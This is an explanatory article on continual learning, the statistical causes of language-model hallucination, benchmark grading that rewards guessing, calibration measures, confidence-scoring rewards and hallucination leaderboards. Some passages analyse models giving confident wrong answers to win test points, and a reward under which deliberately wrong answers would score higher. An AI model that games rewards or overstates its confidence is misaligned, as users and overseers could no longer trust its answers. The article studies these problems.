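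Changing the weights involves the same trade-off, because with a larger update the model learns the new lesson faster but overwrites more of the old ones. However, none of the systems tested changed its weights, so the results can't show whether weight updates would work better than text.

Newer models learn more from text. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news article on Anthropic's research, that on the database task Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses, while Claude Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from their notes. If this trend continues, models may get some of the benefits of continual learning without any change to their weights.

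*AgentCL*, another test from 2026, addresses a weakness in earlier work that put tasks in a row without examining how they were related. A low gain could then mean either that a system failed to learn or that there was nothing useful to carry over from one task to the next. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test memory and whether agents can combine what they learned in different tasks. Its standard for a good learner also includes avoiding interference from irrelevant experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies the idea of related tasks to office work, with 120 series of five linked assignments drawn from 89 professional roles.

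### What current products do

The best-known memory features do not change the weights, though their names might suggest it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses "dreaming" for a process that organises and corrects an agent's stored memory. OpenAI uses the same word for a background process in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Now Builds Better Memory by 'Dreaming' Between Chats* (Torres, 2026) reports that this process extracts facts from past conversations and puts them in a memory bank. Unlike these two processes, dreaming in Google's framework trains the model.

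Google Research still described deployed models as largely static in October 2026, and no major chat assistant is known to update its weights continuously as people talk to it. Developers can still use conversations or ratings to improve a model, but more slowly, by training a new version on them and releasing it after testing. They can do this often for a narrow tool such as code autocomplete, but each version stays fixed while it serves requests.

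### The case for and against fixed weights

If a model's weights kept changing after release, corrections could last. The model could learn a company's procedures on Monday and use them on Tuesday without rereading them, and a new law could become part of its general knowledge. With fixed weights, a harmful habit discovered after release stays until the developer replaces the model, although the harness can sometimes block the habit's effects.

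The main loss from frequent updates would be the ability to test a model once and rely on the result. Suppose each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is then 11 percent with monthly updates (1 − 0.99^12) and 97 percent with daily updates (1 − 0.99^365). Daily updates may each carry less risk because they are smaller, but they would also leave less time for testing. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also learned, so an update meant to teach something unrelated could weaken it.

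Failures would also become harder to investigate. To reproduce an answer, the developer would need to have saved the exact version of the model that produced it. Two users could get different advice because they asked an hour apart.

Test results for a model can become invalid even if its weights are frozen, because its knowledge goes out of date and search results, stored notes and changes to the harness can alter its behaviour. But with fixed weights, testers have a definite object to test and can rule out a change to the weights when something goes wrong.

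Developers could get some of the benefits of both by updating a copy on a schedule, repeating the old tests alongside new ones, and keeping the previous version available. Adapters make it easier to undo a change. Fan and colleagues point out that their model's edits are short programs that people can read and reverse. Reading an edit shows only what changed, so a reviewer would still have to run the model to find out what the change does, even for an instruction as simple as adding 0.5 to a setting in dozens of layers.

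## Why models give confident answers when they are unsure

Search and retraining can supply missing facts, but a model also needs to respond sensibly when it still lacks one. In November 2025, researchers asked three chat assistants what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of replying that they didn't know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

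The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a Nature paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They explain such answers in two stages. Pretraining produces models that generate plausible falsehoods about rare facts, even if every training text is true. Most tests then give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who choose models by their test scores favour models that guess.

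### Why pretraining produces errors

A model trained on true text could avoid making false statements by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier and longer version of the work, point out that either model would be bad at predicting text in general, which is what pretraining trains a model to do.

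Their proof links generating true text to a simpler task, judging whether a given text is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which is all true, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The theorem is

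err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error;
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misjudges in the test ("iiv" is short for "is it valid");
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones, and 1/|E| is the threshold;
- δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

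The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors when it generates text. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects many true statements, it gives a low probability to a large part of the training text. When δ is small, the model generates low-probability text about as often as such text occurs in training. If false statements far outnumber true ones, true statements can make up only a small part of this generated text, so most of it must be false.

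Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The model's error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73 percent.

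The bound does not constrain a model that always says "I don't know", because such a model has a large δ. It gives that answer every time, whereas people who write about birthdays usually give a date.

The result depends on δ being small, a weak form of calibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated its high-probability texts too often, lowering all those probabilities together would improve its predictions, so further training would tend to lower them. OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so. This fits the theory, although calibration on multiple-choice questions is not quite what δ measures.

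The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products, because post-training can move a model away from the frequencies in its training text. Vempala (2025) says in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the theorem, that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

### Facts that appear only once

Turning the bound into an expected error rate requires an estimate of how much the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these people appear only once. A statement picked at random then has a 20 percent chance of being about someone the other 999 do not mention. By the same reasoning, about 20 percent of new statements from the same sources would be about people missing from the training set.

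A base model cannot know the birthdays of people it has never seen, so it should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. That figure is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. Because the errors concern people the model has never seen, it could remember all 200 birthdays that appeared once and still make them.

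The full statement is that, with at least 99 percent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, a billion examples and δ at zero, the bound is 18.9 percent. With a million examples it is only 7.7 percent, because the term that allows for chance is much larger.

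The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, assumes that the training data contains no clue to the missing answers. One can then treat each missing birthday as if it were chosen only after training, so the model does no better than a coin toss when it judges whether a date is right. The supplement also describes a calibrated program that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest. The program's error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

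The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another, but real answers may be easier to predict. For example, a first name that was fashionable for only a decade is a clue to someone's year of birth, and a model that learned such clues would make fewer errors.

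Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, and the theorem already accounts for such text. A calibrated model would produce the phrase about as often as the writers did, but the writers' gaps in knowledge are different from the model's.

Kalai and Vempala first proved a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for text generated without prompts or abstentions. For example, if half of the reports of what someone had for lunch last Tuesday appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunch reports that a calibrated model generates should be false. According to the Nature paper, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between hallucinations, facts that appear only once, and calibration.

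The minimum rate of invented answers should be low for titles of books and articles, because web pages, CVs and indexes repeat them. Yet models have often invented references, and in one case lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for citing court cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model's limited capacity may be the cause. The singleton rate sets only the minimum, and a model can invent answers much more often for other reasons.

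### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations but has not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues think this is partly because of how developers compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would score about ten points more than one that abstains, but it would also make about 3,640 false statements. Guessing gives a higher average score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

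Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined grade answers this way, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates chat replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, an invented answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

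A penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for wild guesses. Suppose a test should encourage a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

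| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score, 60% chance of being right | Average score, 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

Some exams for people already work like this, including several of India's national entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know the penalty, but tests for language models have usually applied penalties without mentioning them in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one level of caution for every situation, but stating it lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain when a mistake would have serious consequences.

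They also want the best-known tests to adopt open rubrics. Separate hallucination tests already exist but have little influence if a cautious model loses points on all the tests that developers advertise.

### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 the researchers tested how the grading affects a developer's choice. They ran four models at their default settings on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. If they don't, it abstains.

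In some runs the models received only the question, as is usual with a closed rubric. In others they also received the scoring rule, which gave credit for abstaining equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty of 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
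| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rate can be worked out from the first two columns. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent of the questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. Many users would be happy with that exchange, but GPT-5 would lose seven points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, and the other three models would also score lower.

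A penalty of 1 made the check worthwhile even when the models were not given an open rubric stating the penalty. In the "open, no penalty" column, the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers, because abstaining is pointless without a penalty. The gains in that column are therefore not evidence about abstention.

Stating the penalty changed the models' behavior. Under a penalty of 1 and without the check, mentioning the penalty in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that less than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right.

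The researchers also compared two smaller OpenAI models. When given only the question, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was the better model, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8 percent to o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

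### Do test scores really shape models?

The SimpleQA experiment shows what a developer who cares only about accuracy would choose. It does not show that developers choose this way, and the researchers did not train any models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed influence of evaluations is indirect, in that developers select training data, methods and model versions that lead to high scores.

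This influence seems to have limits. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so the company must have given weight to other things.

Post-training may encourage guessing more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. If so, new rules for public tests would not fully solve the problem. Training that rewards answers for passing a program's check can also encourage guessing. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, training reinforces every lucky guess and never reinforces "I don't know". Developers could correct this by changing the reward, even if leaderboards stay the same.

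Open rubrics might also teach a model to abstain only when a question mentions a penalty, and to keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, and that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect.

### How a model can tell what it knows

A penalty can improve a model's choices only if the model has some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it does. When free to abstain, it answered 36.8 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those right. When told to guess, it answered nearly every question. The share it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it got wrong rose by 55.9 points. Only about 9 percent of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

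Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in autumn. When a model has no good basis for choosing one date over another, its answer is likely to change between attempts, which is why the check on SimpleQA caught so many errors.

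Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of this kind inside small open models. They asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the numbers that the model computes at the last token of each name into a few components from a large learned set.

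Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smallest model, one component was active for the made-up player Wilson Brown, the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", but not for LeBron James or "12 Angry Men". The components that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

The researchers tested whether these components affect the answer by changing them while the model was running. When they strengthened the "unknown" component in the chat version of the smallest Gemma, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously refused. Removing the "unknown" component from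 the weights made the model refuse much less often.

Besides triggering a refusal, the "unknown" component appears to interfere with recall by weakening the attention that normally carries facts from the name to the end of the question.

The autoencoders were built from the base model, yet the components they found controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to use a signal that pretraining already produced. This fits the two-stage account well. A base model may have an internal sign that a name is unfamiliar and still produce a specific answer, because specific answers usually follow such questions in its training text.

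However, the changes were large, about twice the typical size of the model's internal numbers in those layers, and the effects were weaker in the 8- and 9-billion-weight models. Today's commercial models are much larger and may work differently. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. It might know a politician's party and country but not their birthday, and a strong signal that the name is familiar could then encourage a wrong answer.

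### Errors in reasoning

The singleton rate applies to facts that nobody can work out, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. The later theorem covers errors of every kind, but it is less informative about errors on rule-based facts. It implies that a model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will generate wrong ones, but it does not explain why the model cannot tell them apart.

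For example, when asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The same company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. V3 had seen the spelling before, but it probably struggled because it receives tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied cases in which a model has the relevant facts and still answers wrongly. One of their questions is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Hu and colleagues argue that the common association between short distances and walking outweighs this detail.

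One test used 500 everyday questions with traps like this one. Google's model got 3.6 percent wrong, OpenAI's 8.8 percent, Anthropic's 16.2 percent and DeepSeek's 36.4 percent. In another test, with 2,925 questions, models had to choose between two similar scientists when a single fact in the description ruled one out. Error rates in one version ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of the cases where a model chose wrongly, it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

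Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model, but it is less convincing than their experiments. They assume that the rest of the question does not change how strongly the language model favours one of the two candidates over the other. That assumption almost guarantees that the more familiar candidate wins.

A penalty for wrong answers would do little to prevent such mistakes if the model shows no sign of doubt. A model that is 99 percent sure that one should walk to the car wash would still answer if the confidence threshold were 90 percent. The same problem arises with outdated facts.

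## Measuring and reducing unwarranted confidence

A forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain is doing well if it rains on about six in ten such days. Researchers judge language models the same way. They collect many answers, record how confident the model was in each, and compare its confidence with how often it was right.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use two common measures. To find the calibration error, they sort a model's answers into ten groups by confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

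calibration error = Σ_g (n_g / N) × |share right in g − average confidence in g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the confidence in an answer and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives 90 percent confidence for five answers, of which three are right, and 60 percent for the other five, of which three are also right. The gap is 0.3 among the 90 percent answers and zero among the rest, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The Brier score is

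(3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.285

The table compares this with two other ways the model could have rated the same ten answers. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
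| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for right answers, 10% for wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model that assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer, and gets 60 percent of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The model in the last row has a higher calibration error but is far more useful. A low calibration error therefore means little without one of the other two measures.

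### Three signs of confidence that can disagree

The probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer are the most direct sign of its confidence. But they measure how likely a wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. If a model puts half its probability on "1648" and half on "in 1648", neither wording looks certain, even though both give the same year. Many hosted services also don't show these probabilities to customers.

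Users can ask a model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but the answer is generated text and need not match the model's token probabilities. Damani and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence is too high. They also cite Tian and colleagues, who found that in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was still better calibrated than the token probabilities.

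In Damani's tests on questions about a set of paragraphs, the token probabilities of one model's answers distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the confidence it stated. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, while the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. But the probabilities were much too high overall, with a calibration error of 0.36. The model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then mostly copies it into the final answer, and the copied tokens get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

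Agreement among repeated samples is a third sign, and semantic entropy is its best-known form. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a paper in *Nature* in 2024 made it widely known as a way to detect hallucinations. The software samples several answers to one question and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. It then computes

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose ten samples give "1648" five times, "In 1648" three times and "It was signed in 1648" twice. Counted as three different texts, they have an entropy of 1.03. Grouped by meaning, they have an entropy of zero. If the five, three and two answers had named three different years, the entropy would be 1.03 after grouping as well, and a harness could flag the question as one on which the model is guessing.

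Measuring the entropy of a model's answers requires ten answers instead of one, and it works best when answers are short enough to compare. Its main weakness is that the entropy is also zero when a model makes the same mistake every time, as often happens with outdated facts.

Later work has tried to get more information from the samples or to do without them. According to Damani and colleagues, Aichberger and colleagues generate varied but plausible replies so that a few samples reveal more of the model's uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues found that the numbers inside a model contain information about whether an answer is true that is missing from its text.

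### Whether reinforcement learning harms calibration

The usual reward for reasoning gives credit only for right answers. Damani and colleagues tested how this reward affects the calibration of Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion weights.

The researchers used HotpotQA questions that need facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the examples included both of the needed paragraphs, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both. With careful reading, a model can therefore often detect that it lacks the information it needs. The researchers trained the model on 20,000 examples, then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other tests of facts, maths, science and common sense.

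| | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward that scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

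Training under the ordinary reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because more of the model's answers were right. The model seems to have learned to claim certainty almost always. A model that is right 63 percent of the time and always reports 100 percent confidence would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the values in the table. The other tests show the same pattern, with 53.9 percent of answers correct and a calibration error of 0.46.

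The base model was already badly overconfident, so ordinary training removed little useful calibration. Other results are mostly similar, including OpenAI's for GPT-4. Kirichenko and colleagues, cited by Damani's team, found that training for reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining. The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Mei and colleagues found that it can make models even more overconfident, but that models can improve their confidence estimates by reviewing their own reasoning.

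The last row of the table is the best evidence that reinforcement learning does not in itself cause unwarranted confidence, because that result comes from the same training method with a different reward.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

In that version, the model writes an answer, an analysis of how sure it should be, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

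where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90 percent costs 0.81. A wrong answer at 10 percent costs only 0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, and its value there is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and gains nothing by choosing a bad answer and stating low confidence in it.

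That second property depends on the Brier score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another standard penalty, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would favor deliberate errors. An answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. By this calculation, a deliberate error scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

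The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On the other tests the error was still 0.21, so a user could not rely on a stated "80 percent" for an unfamiliar kind of question. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers in different runs. On HotpotQA its confidence in the competing answers to a question added up to about 100 percent, as it should, but on unfamiliar tests the total was often higher.

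Written analysis helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the new model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its output from 249 tokens to 113.

A separate classifier that rates another model's answers is a strong alternative to the new reward. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems, both methods reached a calibration error of 0.10, and the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, the classifier requires a second large model, and it did less well on unfamiliar tests. The team also tried giving the main model worked examples of uncertainty analysis before training. This improved calibration further but cut accuracy on other tests to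 43.8 percent, below the base model's 47.8 percent, probably because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

Good confidence estimates can also make answers more accurate. In one study, a vote among several runs produced more accurate answers when each vote was weighted by its stated confidence than when a simple majority decided.

Because p² is never negative, this reward gives a model no reason to abstain. The model always answers, and the user or the harness has to decide how much confidence is enough. Damani's results come from one small model, so they don't show how well the method would work on today's leading models. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, also from 2025, Mohamadi, Wang and Li took a more direct approach and penalized wrong answers but not abstentions during training.

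### How often leading models guess

The most widely quoted figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

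Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The test's main score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, keeps this definition. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59 percent, it has given wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 and partial answers or none to 164. This rate differs from the share of its answers that were wrong, which is 28 percent here (236 of 836, leaving out partial answers).

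In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4 percent at medium reasoning effort and 11 percent at high. Because the rate varies with this setting, which controls how much thinking text the model generates, any comparison has to name the setting as well as the model.

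The published percentages give a rough count of answers per 1,000 questions on the current version. The number of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 each follow from that model's other two figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or none | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% | 54 |
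| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 790 | 120 | 90 | about 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 has the best main score of any model tested because it gets far more questions right, although it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest. A year earlier, no model scored above 4.8 and only three of 36 scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Much of the progress since then has come from greater knowledge, while the tendency of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models to guess has changed much less.

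The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 800 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 100. Its rate is 50 percent, because it answered wrongly on half of the 200 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to the 100 it skipped, its rate rises to 100 percent, even though it makes no new mistakes. Wrong answers also don't always indicate bad calibration, since a well-calibrated model that answers at 60 percent confidence will be wrong 40 percent of the time.

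A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining to answer the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8 percent, for example.

### What the spread says about inevitability

Leading models' rates of confident falsehoods range from 4 percent to nearly 60 percent. If such falsehoods were an unavoidable result of predicting text, the rates should be similar. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this variation because it does not apply to models after post-training.

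A company's rate can change quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives 15 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon by September 2026, on the older set of questions. On the current set, OpenAI's rate rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

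The test does not settle how these models behave in ordinary use, because its instructions tell them to be cautious, which few users do. A low rate could partly reflect how well a model follows those instructions, and a model that readily abstains on the test might still guess when nobody has told it not to.

### Whether caution costs useful answers

On the older questions, Argon got 50 percent right and GPT-6 Astra 63 percent, with hallucination rates of 15 and 51 percent. Per 1,000 questions, Astra gave 130 more right answers than Argon and about 114 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses one point, the two are nearly level, with published scores of 42 and 43. If it loses three points, Argon would score 275 on those 1,000 questions and Astra 63. Someone who will act on answers without checking them should therefore prefer Argon, though someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Astra.

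Part of that gap may reflect what the models know rather than how cautious they are, so comparing models from one developer is more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2 percent of the questions right, up from 65.4 percent for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, and the main score did not change. On the current questions, Carbon at high effort gave 100 more right answers than Argon and about 25 more wrong ones, a much better trade-off.

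Caution therefore seems to lower accuracy. Argon's accuracy was also five points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But Carbon, with its far lower hallucination rate, gets only about 70 fewer questions right per 1,000 than Opus 5.5 and makes about 130 fewer errors.

How much caution is right depends on the task. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding. The company has since added the hallucination rate to its general ranking of models, where a low rate has a weight of 5 percent and accuracy on the same questions has a weight of 10 percent (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a penalty for guessing in the tests that developers advertise, though the weight is small.

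### What developers ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, was published in May 2024 and ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, asks Claude to acknowledge when it is unsure or does not know, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

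Damani's reward produces the same ranking as OpenAI's. If "confident" means 100 percent, "hedged" means 60 percent, and giving no answer earns 0, then a confident right answer earns 1, a hedged right answer 0.84, a hedged wrong answer −0.36 and a confident wrong answer −1. An ordinary reward of one point for a right answer scores both kinds of wrong answer the same as no answer. A developer can publish the right ranking and still train with a reward that reflects only part of it, and the rates on AA-Omniscience suggest that written rules alone have not been enough.

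### How readers respond to confident wording

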